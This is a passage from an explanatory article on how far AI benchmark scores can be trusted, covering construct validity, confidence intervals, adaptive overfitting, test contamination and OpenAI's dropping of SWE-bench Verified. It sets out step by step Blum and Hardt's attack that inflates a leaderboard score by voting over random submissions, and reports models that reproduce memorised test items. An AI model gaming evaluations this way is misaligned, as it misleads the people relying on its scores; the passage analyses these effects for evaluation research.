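The test has 1,000 classes, 120 of which are breeds of dog. Each picture has one official label, but about 20% of the pictures fit several, so the contest gives a model five guesses and counts the answer as right if the official label is among them. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" count as right. Guessing two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign counts as wrong, even if the picture shows the dog in a street with a mailbox and a sign.

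Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores don't give error rates for image classification in general, but that models with higher scores will probably do better on other image tasks too. That is enough for tracking progress in the field, but a buyer can't use the scores to predict how many errors a model will make on the buyer's own photographs.

To justify using a model, a score must also reflect how much right and wrong answers matter in that use. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this consequential validity. Their example is GraphCast, a neural network that beat a leading physics-based system on several important measures of WeatherBench, a weather forecasting benchmark. But energy planners need to know how uncertain a forecast is, and GraphCast did not provide that.

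### How benchmark papers define what they measure

A claim that a model has some ability can't be precise if nobody has defined that ability. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) divide measurement into four levels: the broad everyday concept, an explicit definition of it, the test, and the scores. They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go from the everyday concept to the test with little or no definition in between.

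*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked how common such gaps are. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model cut these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. For each paper, they answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions.

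About 78% of the papers defined what they measured. The reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. 53% of the papers gave some evidence for construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Some of these figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. But the share of papers with statistical tests is low, and that share is fairly simple to count.

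Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

- Define what the benchmark measures, and test its components separately.
- Keep other skills, such as following complicated instructions, from affecting the score.
- Choose questions that represent the whole task.
- If the questions come from an older dataset, report its limitations.
- Check for contamination and keep some questions private.
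- Report uncertainty and use statistical tests.
- Analyse the errors that models make.
- Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of the ability.

Their example of an unrepresentative choice is much like the test without carries. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on these problems would not predict how well it does with larger numbers.

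They also examine GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and judge it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They consider it weaker evidence of logical reasoning, since the problems also test reading and arithmetic. Contamination has probably also raised scores on it over time.

### Tests named after general abilities

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a well-known benchmark from 2018, is named after what its scores are meant to show. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) looked at how GLUE's tasks were chosen. Its makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped many for practical reasons such as licences, awkward formats or tasks that were already too easy. The remaining eight or nine tasks were all in English, and all asked for a judgement about a sentence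 or a pair of sentences. No theory of language understanding guided the choice, and the tasks did not properly cover negation, for example.

Raji and colleagues argue that adding questions to a benchmark does not turn it into a test of general ability. They compare a benchmark presented as a test of general ability to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for tall things, but its door marked "Everything Else" leads outside, and adding more rooms would not make the collection complete. They recommend using benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks and studying broader abilities with other methods, such as systematic sets of test cases and error analysis.

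Their concern is partly about how companies and journalists use benchmark names. In January 2021, after its model scored above humans on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, Microsoft called the result a milestone toward general AI. In 2024 *Nature* ran the headline that AI now beats humans at basic tasks. Melanie Mitchell replied in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* that beating humans on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability itself.

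Raji and colleagues don't deny that a narrow test may still be useful. ImageNet ranks models well, even though it doesn't test vision in general. Salaudeen and colleagues borrow a similar position from the psychologists Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen. If scores on olympiad problems reliably predict scores in college algebra, people may use them for that prediction even if nobody agrees whether the problems measure reasoning, pattern recognition or something else.

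This defence is sound, but it requires a measured link between the test and the outcome for models similar to the one in question. Rankings can reverse, as they did for the two-column adder and the carry-dropper on longer numbers. Accurate prediction is also weak evidence of which ability is responsible, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on many others.

### When a model fails the test

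Concluding from a low score that a model lacks an ability also requires an argument. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker says on a particular occasion. A tired speaker, for example, may make grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the grammar. For a model, competence is what it can do under suitable conditions, and performance is what it does in a given test.

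If the full adder writes its answers in words and the scoring program accepts only digits, the adder scores 0% even though its addition is correct. About 21% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed required a particular output format, which can itself be difficult for a model. They advise testing the format separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting mistake doesn't count as a failure at the task.

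A model can also fail a single attempt at a task it is able to do. Bean and colleagues cite work by Phuong and colleagues, who repeated their tests and found that the highest scores came from answers the models rarely gave, so the models could do the tasks but were unlikely to. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, 100 independent attempts will include at least one success about 87% of the time. A success among many attempts is evidence of ability only if lucky guesses are rare. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time.

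Strong models sometimes fail at easy questions. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got one GSM8K question wrong, and that some models advised walking to a nearby car wash to have a car cleaned. The article compares these mistakes to human cognitive biases, where people answer wrongly because they haven't thought carefully. It would be strange to conclude from one missed question that GPT-5.5 Pro can't do school arithmetic.

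The data may also lack information that a model needs. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a 2017 contest in which 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out, using survey data on about 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19. That might mean that such outcomes are unpredictable, or that the survey missed some of their causes. Researchers who later interviewed some of the families found causes that no model could have used because they were not in the data, such as one child's strong support from people outside her immediate family.

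Whether competence or performance matters more depends on the claim. To rule out that a model could help build a weapon, an evaluator needs to know what it can do at its best, with good instructions and many attempts. A business that wants the model to keep its accounts needs to know how often it is right in ordinary use, because errors can do harm even when there is an explanation for them.

### Rewriting a headline

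Developers have presented scores on GPQA as evidence that a model "reasons at graduate level", in almost these words. Salaudeen and colleagues give an example from Anthropic in 2024. GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that non-experts would struggle even with a web search. GPQA Diamond is a selection of 198 of these questions. On 1 September 2026, the *GPQA Diamond* page of Vals AI, a company that tests models, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, or 189 right answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

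"Graduate level" describes the questions, and a model that answers them correctly may still be unable to do what a graduate student does, such as planning experiments and finding mistakes in months of work. The questions cover only three sciences, so saying that the model "reasons", without qualification, is too broad. Salaudeen and colleagues add that the designers' own evidence does not separate scientific reasoning from knowledge of the field or memorisation, and that nobody had compared the scores with results on real graduate exams.

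The answer options also affect scores. Chandak and colleagues gave models the GPQA Diamond questions that have one clear answer even without options. When the models had to write their own answers, accuracy fell by more than 20%, and the best model reached 60%. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less, but the 95.45% comes from a test with options. The questions have also been public for years, and outsiders can't check whether they were in the training data.

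The supported version of the headline is then: "In Vals AI's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose the right option for 95% of 198 difficult, publicly available questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is not known whether it had seen them before." The broader claim may still be true, but each step towards it needs its own evidence:

| Claim about the model | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It does as well on new questions of this kind | Results on questions written after its training ended |
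| It can answer them without options | Results on written answers |
| It would pass a doctoral qualifying exam in these subjects | Results on such exams, or a demonstrated link between them and GPQA scores |
| It reasons at graduate level in the sciences | Agreement with other tests of scientific reasoning, and evidence that recall does not explain the scores |

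## Estimating performance on new questions of the same kind

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview correctly answered 189 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, but this result only shows how it did on those questions. To estimate its accuracy on new questions of the same kind, a tester needs the three conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka list: enough questions, questions drawn independently from one population, and a model that is independent of the questions. If all three hold, a standard formula gives the margin of error. If the questions are related to each other, the true margin is usually wider than the formula gives. If the model depends on the questions, the score is probably too high.

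### The margin of error

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. With p for the score and n for the number of questions, the standard error is

√[p(1 − p)/n] = √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) ≈ 0.0095

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Here that is 1.9 percentage points, giving an interval from 88.1% to 91.9%. If testers drew many fresh sets of 1,000 questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the expected accuracy. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions.

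This binomial interval uses an approximation that works poorly on short tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. A corrected version gives about 92% to 98% for the GPQA Diamond result. GPT-5.6 Sol, second on the same list, scored only half a question lower, so their order means very little.

Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the description-length bound, doesn't need the approximation and can cover many models at once. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state it for k models that somebody fixed before drawing the questions. The chance that at least one score is more than ε away from that model's expected accuracy is at most

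2k × e^(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for ε gives √[ln(2k/0.05)/(2n)]. With 1,000 questions, the margin is ±4.3 percentage points for one model and ±8.0 for 10,000 models.

| Questions | Binomial interval at 90% | Hoeffding, one model | Hoeffding, 10,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 | ±13.6 | ±25.4 |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 | ±4.3 | ±8.0 |
| 10,000 | ±0.6 | ±1.4 | ±2.5 |

The margin grows with the number of models because some will score well by luck. If 10,000 models all had an expected accuracy of 90% and made unrelated mistakes, the best score would be about 93.5%. Anyone who chose that model for its score would overestimate its accuracy by about 3.5 points, even without cheating. Hoeffding's margin is wider than 3.5 points because it holds for models of any accuracy.

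The difference between two models can be measured more precisely than either score when both take the same test. If one model scores 90% and another 88% on separate tests of 1,000 questions each, the 2-point difference has a margin of error of ±2.7 points and could easily be due to chance. If they instead take the same test, and both fail the same 90 questions while the first fails 10 others and the second fails 30 others, the margin falls to ±1.2 points because the models differ on only 40 questions. Blum and Hardt use a paired test of this kind because competing models often make the same mistakes.

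### When questions are related

Suppose the 1,000 questions come in groups of ten, with each group about a different passage of text. A model that misreads a passage will tend to get several questions about it wrong, so the tenth question adds less information than the first. With m questions per group and a correlation of ρ between answers in the same group, the variance of the score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the value given by the simple formula. If ρ is 0.2, the factor is 2.8 and the margin grows from ±1.9 to ±3.1 points. If the model always gets a whole group right or a whole group wrong, ρ is 1, and the test gives only as much information as 100 independent questions, with a margin of ±5.9 points.

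A contest on the machine-learning platform Kaggle had about 4,000 test items, all brain recordings from the same seven people. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, treat it as effectively a very small test. The recordings may be enough to estimate how well a model does on those seven people, but they are weak evidence of how well it would do on other people.

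Asking the same question several times creates the same problem. Five answers to each of 200 questions make 1,000 answers, but if the model always repeats itself, the margin of error is still ±4.2 points, the same as for 200 answers. Some researchers now allow for this by adding a term for each question or source to their statistical analysis. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) adds one for each prompt. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), which compares language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 papers, adds one for each paper. It found no evidence that four of the models differed from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

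### Accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy beyond it

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a report on such methods, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3). The report distinguishes two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's own fixed questions, while generalised accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to them.

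Benchmark accuracy can be uncertain too, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model always gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and has an even chance on each of the other 200. Its benchmark accuracy is 90%. A tester who sees only the answers can estimate it with these margins:

| Attempts per question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalised accuracy |
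|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.4 | ±1.9 |
| 10 | ±0.4 | ±1.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±1.2 |

More attempts can remove the uncertainty about a model's accuracy on these 1,000 questions, but only more questions can reduce the uncertainty that comes from which questions happened to be on the test. The usual formula gives ±1.9 for a single attempt, which is right for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to show that they differ on similar questions.

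Keller and colleagues recommend generalised linear mixed models, a standard tool in other fields. In the simplest form, the chance p that a language model answers a question correctly follows

ln[p/(1 − p)] = a + u

Here a is the language model's ability, and u is higher for easier questions. A language model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of answering an average question (u = 0) correctly and a 50% chance on a hard one (u = −2). The method treats the values of u as random draws from a bell curve because the benchmark's questions represent a larger population. It estimates each model's ability and the curve's width from the answers, then averages p over the curve to get the generalised accuracy.

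They applied this to 22 leading language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a test in many languages). According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the mixed model's estimates of generalised accuracy on GPQA Diamond were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the language models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the language models.

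The method also separates differences in difficulty between questions from inconsistency between attempts at the same question. In BIG-Bench Hard, the language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Their answers to the same question were more consistent for the tables than for the arguments, but some table questions were much harder than others. Repeated attempts would therefore improve the estimate of generalised accuracy more for the arguments, while improving it for the tables would require more questions.

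Testers can partly check the assumptions behind the narrower intervals, such as the bell curve, against the data. It is harder to check what population the questions represent. Experts wrote the GPQA questions rather than drawing them at random from a list of all similar questions, so an interval for generalised accuracy is best read as an estimate of accuracy on another set that similar experts might write under the same rules. The interval also doesn't correct for questions that were in the training data.

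### How reusing a test leads to overfitting

Researchers often test a model, change it in response to the score, and test it again. After several rounds, the model depends on the test questions even if it never trained on them. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse. The formula for 10,000 models doesn't cover it because each score influences the next model.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows how large the effect can be. It requires no knowledge of the task. For a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, it might go like this:

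1. Submit 1,000 lists of random answers and note their scores.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%, about half of them.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the remaining lists gave, and submit the result.

The best of the random lists will score about 55%, and the final list about 71%. Each list in the vote matches the right answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. On new questions, the same method still amounts to guessing and gets 50%, so the 71% score is off by 21 points. Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 models fixed in advance is only 7.3 points.

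Ordinary data analysis can have a similar effect. *Guilt Free Data Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation in which an analyst had 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, but its true accuracy was 50%.

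Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out set. The program compares each model's scores on the training and held-out data. If the two are close, say within 4 points, it returns only the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out examples. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and it stops after giving a fixed number of these noisy scores. It also adds noise to the threshold. In the simulation, the program prevented the overfitting, although its estimates could be off by up to 4 points.

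Blum and Hardt designed a simpler version for contests, the Ladder, which shows a new score only if the entry beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. With a margin of 1 point and a previous best of 90%, an entry that scores 90.6% still shows as 90%, so the contestant can't exploit the small difference. An entry that scores 91.3% is rounded to 91%. The possible error grows far more slowly with the number of entries than under ordinary scoring. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that the Ladder can cause severe overfitting when the test set is small.

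Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve the problem if developers still see the scores. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, a contest with abstract puzzles. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Even if 10,000 models had been chosen before anyone saw a score, Hoeffding's margin for all of them on 100 questions would be ±25 percentage points.

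### How much overfitting researchers have found

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 to test the effect of reusing the same test sets. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 83% on the original test images to 72% on the new ones, and the best CIFAR-10 model's fell from 98.4% to 95.5%.

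A drop like this can have three causes: chance in drawing the new images, overfitting to the old ones, or a difference between the two populations of images. Chance is too small, since the margin for 10,000 images is at most ±1 point. Overfitting is an unlikely main cause, because the newer, more accurate models lost less. For ImageNet, the scores closely followed

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

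so each point gained on the old set brought 1.11 points on the new one. For CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.69.

To see how much the choice of images mattered, Recht and colleagues asked paid workers which candidate photographs showed a given class, then built three correctly labelled test sets from the candidates. On average, 73% of workers had picked each image in the first set, 85% in the second and 93% in the third. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the first set than on the original test, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. So a seemingly minor choice in building a test can change scores by about 14 points. This choice doesn't explain the original drop, though, because the set with the largest drop was also the one that best matched the original test, where an average of 71% of workers had picked each image.

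Recht and colleagues also use a simple model to explain why the scores fell while the ranking held. Much like the mixed model, it gives each image a difficulty and each classifier a skill. In one version, making the images somewhat harder lowers one classifier's score from 92% to 86% and another's from 86% to 76%. The order stays the same, and the better classifier loses less. This slightly weakens the argument from the slope, because if harder images alone can produce a slope above 1, the later models could still have overfitted somewhat.

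Kaggle contests provide a cleaner comparison. Kaggle usually divides the test items at random into a public part, whose scores contestants see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. When the division is random, both parts come from the same population. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 entries each. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference was mostly within 2 points and about as often negative as positive. The five exceptions all had very small tests or non-random divisions.

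Overfitting was slightly greater among the top 10% of entries. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, which had 24,532 entries, the best public scores were about 1 point too high. Statistical tests also showed more differences than chance would produce, but most were tiny. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against this kind of overfitting.

Overfitting to the public ranking can still matter for an individual contestant. In a physics contest on Kaggle with close to 2,000 participants, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team came first on the public ranking and eighth on the final one. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows other contests with large gaps between the two rankings and concludes that contestants can easily overfit a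 public ranking. But some of its examples are the contests with the largest gaps, so those examples are poor evidence of what usually happens.

Two observations help explain why there was so little overfitting. Blum and Hardt note that a researcher who uses a test only to see whether a new model clearly beats the last one is in effect following the Ladder. Mania et al. (2019) found in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that ImageNet models agree in their predictions far more than their accuracies alone would imply, and proved that such similarity reduces overfitting. If 10,000 models make nearly the same mistakes, there are fewer chances for a lucky score than if the models were unrelated.

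### Are rankings more reliable than scores?

Moritz Hardt, who worked on both the Ladder and the Kaggle study, argues in *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks because they carry over between datasets better than scores do. His group tested this with ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible, whose images were chosen automatically based on the text around them. They trained the well-known network designs on it from scratch, and the essay reports that the ranking was exactly the same as on ImageNet.

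Many faults in a test affect all models similarly. For example, if a random 10% of the answers to yes-or-no questions are wrong, models with true accuracies of 95% and 85% will score about 86% and 78%, so their order stays the same. It is also easier to compare models that share most of their mistakes than to measure each model's accuracy, as the paired test showed.

But models with similar scores can change places even when the overall order is stable. On the new ImageNet images, AlexNet, a network from 2012, stayed in 64th place, while the first-place model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first. These two models both scored 72.2%. Blum and Hardt compared the top ten entries in a Kaggle contest on photo quality and found that only two of the other nine differed significantly from the leader. A ranking of a wide range of models can be nearly perfect and still be little help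 in choosing between the best two. It also doesn't show whether even the best model makes few enough errors to be useful to a buyer.

Extending Hardt's thesis to language models raises another difficulty. ImageNot trains all the network designs it compares on the same data, which shows which design learns better. Users of language models compare finished products whose training data differ and are mostly secret. Hardt accepts that the stability of the ImageNet period doesn't carry over automatically. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, an October 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, describes him as believing that AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models to the list can change the order at the top. Even on a single task, a worse model can rank higher if its training included more practice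 for the test.

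## Checking for leaked questions and for practice on the test task

Training can raise a model's score on a particular test through contamination or practice. Contamination means that test questions or their answers appear in the training data. Practice, or training on the test task, means training on material like the test's questions but not on the questions themselves. If a test for an adding program includes 27 + 35, the test is contaminated if the developer trained the program on 27 + 35 = 62. Training the program on thousands of other two-digit sums is practice, and may have taught it to add.

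A leak raises the score only on the leaked questions, so a tester can get a fair result by replacing them. Practice on the test task also raises the score on new questions of the same kind. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls contamination "benchleaking" and deliberate practice "benchmaxxing", and finds signs that both have recently got worse.

Leaked questions raise a weak model's score more than a strong model's. Suppose 20% of the questions have leaked and the model gets all of those right. If it would get 40% of new questions right, it scores 52%, which is 12 points too high. If it would get 95% right, it scores 96%, only one point too high. A strong model can therefore have seen much of a test and still score almost the same on it as on new questions.

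### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. The usual method cuts each question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and flags the question if any run also appears in the training text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool that does such exact searches across web-scale collections, and reports several ways that questions get into training data. Some benchmark makers take their questions from the internet. Other benchmarks and online quizzes reuse questions, and papers and blogs print them as examples, as happened with GPQA. Sometimes a question and a web page contain the same passage. Most of the flagged entries contained the answer as well as the question.

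Only people with access to the training data can run such a search, and it misses altered copies. One GSM8K problem has James writing three-page letters to two friends twice a week and asks how many pages he writes in a year (624). A web page with the same problem in French would share no run of words with the original. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) lists other alterations, such as paraphrasing a question, adding answer options or removing part of the text. Software that compares the meaning of passages can catch some of these, but it takes more computation, and someone has to decide how similar two passages must be to count as a match.

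### Getting a model to write out the test

A tester who doesn't have the training data can give a model the first half of a question and see whether it writes the second half word for word. A match may just be a good guess, as Morris and colleagues found with their small models. A failure doesn't rule out a leak, because the model may have stored the answer without the exact wording of the question.

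For multiple-choice tests, testers can hide one option and ask the model to supply it. A model can rarely work out a particular wrong option from the question, so if it supplies that option exactly, it has probably seen it before. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three correctly guessed far fewer options for newly generated questions than for older public ones. They still guessed some options for the new questions, perhaps because the options followed a pattern. Testers therefore need new questions as a baseline for judging how many correct guesses to expect without a leak.

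*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a stricter version, in which a model is unlikely to produce a match by guessing. It applies to base models, which developers have not yet fine-tuned into assistants. The tester shows the model several solved examples and one test question, then lets it keep writing after it answers. Software compares the extra text with the rest of the test set. A question counts as leaked only if the model writes out the whole question, all its options or context, and the reference answer, none of which was in the input.

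ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their reference solutions. It continued through the test in order and reproduced the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9.1%. The study then rescored each model with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among four models. DeepSeek's fell by 1.5 points.

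The recalculated score is a very pessimistic one, because a model might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. The published figures also allow a fairer comparison, ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it did not write out:

| Benchmark | Questions written out | Usual score | Score with those marked wrong | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
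| OpenBookQA (school science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the questions it didn't write out. It may be able to solve such problems, or it may have seen those questions too. The check can confirm a leak, but it can't show that a model never saw a question. Even a strict match can mislead, as it did with WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of nearly identical sentences. All four models wrote out 12–15% of it, perhaps by working out one sentence from the other in the pair.

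A contaminated score may not look suspicious. *Gaperon* (2025) describes an experiment in which test data was deliberately mixed into the last stage of a model's training. This raised the model's average score to the level of the best comparable models but not far beyond it.

### New questions and a twin of GSM8K

If testers write new questions after a model's training has ended, the model can't have stored the answers. However, developers don't always disclose when training ended, a "new" question may be a copy of an old one, and later models may train on the new questions. The new questions may also be harder than the old ones, which would lower accuracy even if the old ones hadn't leaked.

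Testers can reduce this last problem by writing a twin, a new test that matches the old one as closely as possible. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote 2,108 problems in the style of GSM8K without help from a language model. Zhang, Da and colleagues discarded problems that failed a quality check or on which a second solver disagreed. They then selected 1,205 whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's, and also matched the number of steps.

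Several tests compared GSM1k with GSM8K, the benchmark it was written to match. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Other people, given 15 minutes, solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k was not harder for people. Two language models older than GSM8K did about equally well on both.

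Some models scored up to 8% lower on the twin, with consistent gaps in the Phi and Mistral families. A score of 90% on 1,205 questions has a margin of error of ±1.7 points, so chance can't explain the largest gaps. Models with larger gaps also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K (Spearman's r² = 0.36), which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But even Phi-2, which scored 6% lower on the twin, solved more than half of the new problems.

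The leading models of 2024 showed little or no gap. Either their developers had kept the training data cleaner, or the models could solve such problems whether they had seen them or not. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from leaks. Their view is also supported by the fact that a model with 95% accuracy has little to gain from leaked questions.

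A gap can still have other causes. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that GSM1k could be harder than GSM8K in some way that nobody matched, or that models may have adapted to GSM8K's style without storing its questions. The 80.1% of GSM8K that ERNIE wrote out is much more direct evidence of a leak, though it concerns a different model. Zhang, Da and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, and once published it can leak as GSM8K did.

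### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of how well models fix software, until OpenAI found that it contained leaked tasks and faulty ones. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, uses problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a fix. It passes if its fix makes the hidden tests that had failed succeed without breaking other tests. Experts reviewed 1,699 of these tasks to remove faulty ones, and in August 2024 OpenAI published 500 of the reviewed tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

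In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress. It selected the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in at least 82 of them (59.4%).

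In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair does not need. One task was to make a diagram tool use the type information in Python code. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which is not in the description, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description covered only one of the three problems the original programmers had fixed, but the tests checked all three.

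The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 often failed them. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, but OpenAI did not audit the 362 that o3 solved reliably. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and its page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If nobody could pass the 82 tasks from their descriptions alone, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

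OpenAI also found leaks. Its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter had been added in about version 4.1 of the software.

OpenAI looked for more cases by having GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5.2 reproduced the code of one repair from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a repair from only the task's ID. So all three had seen at least some of the tasks or repairs. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recall.

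*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides such a count for four other models, including GPT-5.1. Experts gave each model a task's ID and part of its description, then revealed more of the description each round, without showing any code. Every model gave clear evidence of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the actual repair or the hidden tests.

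The 65% includes weaker evidence, such as naming the right file, which a model can sometimes guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites Liang and colleagues, who found that models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% of the time for projects outside SWE-bench. Chen and colleagues found better evidence that familiarity raised the scores. When they disguised the code by changing names and layout, success rates fell by 6.0–14.4 points, but not on tasks newer than the models.

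A model can also find the answer during the test. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a manual check by Aleithan and colleagues, who found that the problem report or its comments already contained the solution for about a third of successful repairs. A project's stored history can also contain the later human repair, so Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the report and blocks internet access.

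Some developers still use these tests but add extra checks. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened the SWE-bench tests for tasks that showed signs of memorisation and left those tasks out of the main scores for Claude Opus 4.7. *SWE Atlas* also compared models' successful solutions to its own tasks with the reference solutions and found little similarity. That makes word-for-word copying unlikely, although a model could still have remembered the idea behind a fix.

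### When faults and leaks cancel out

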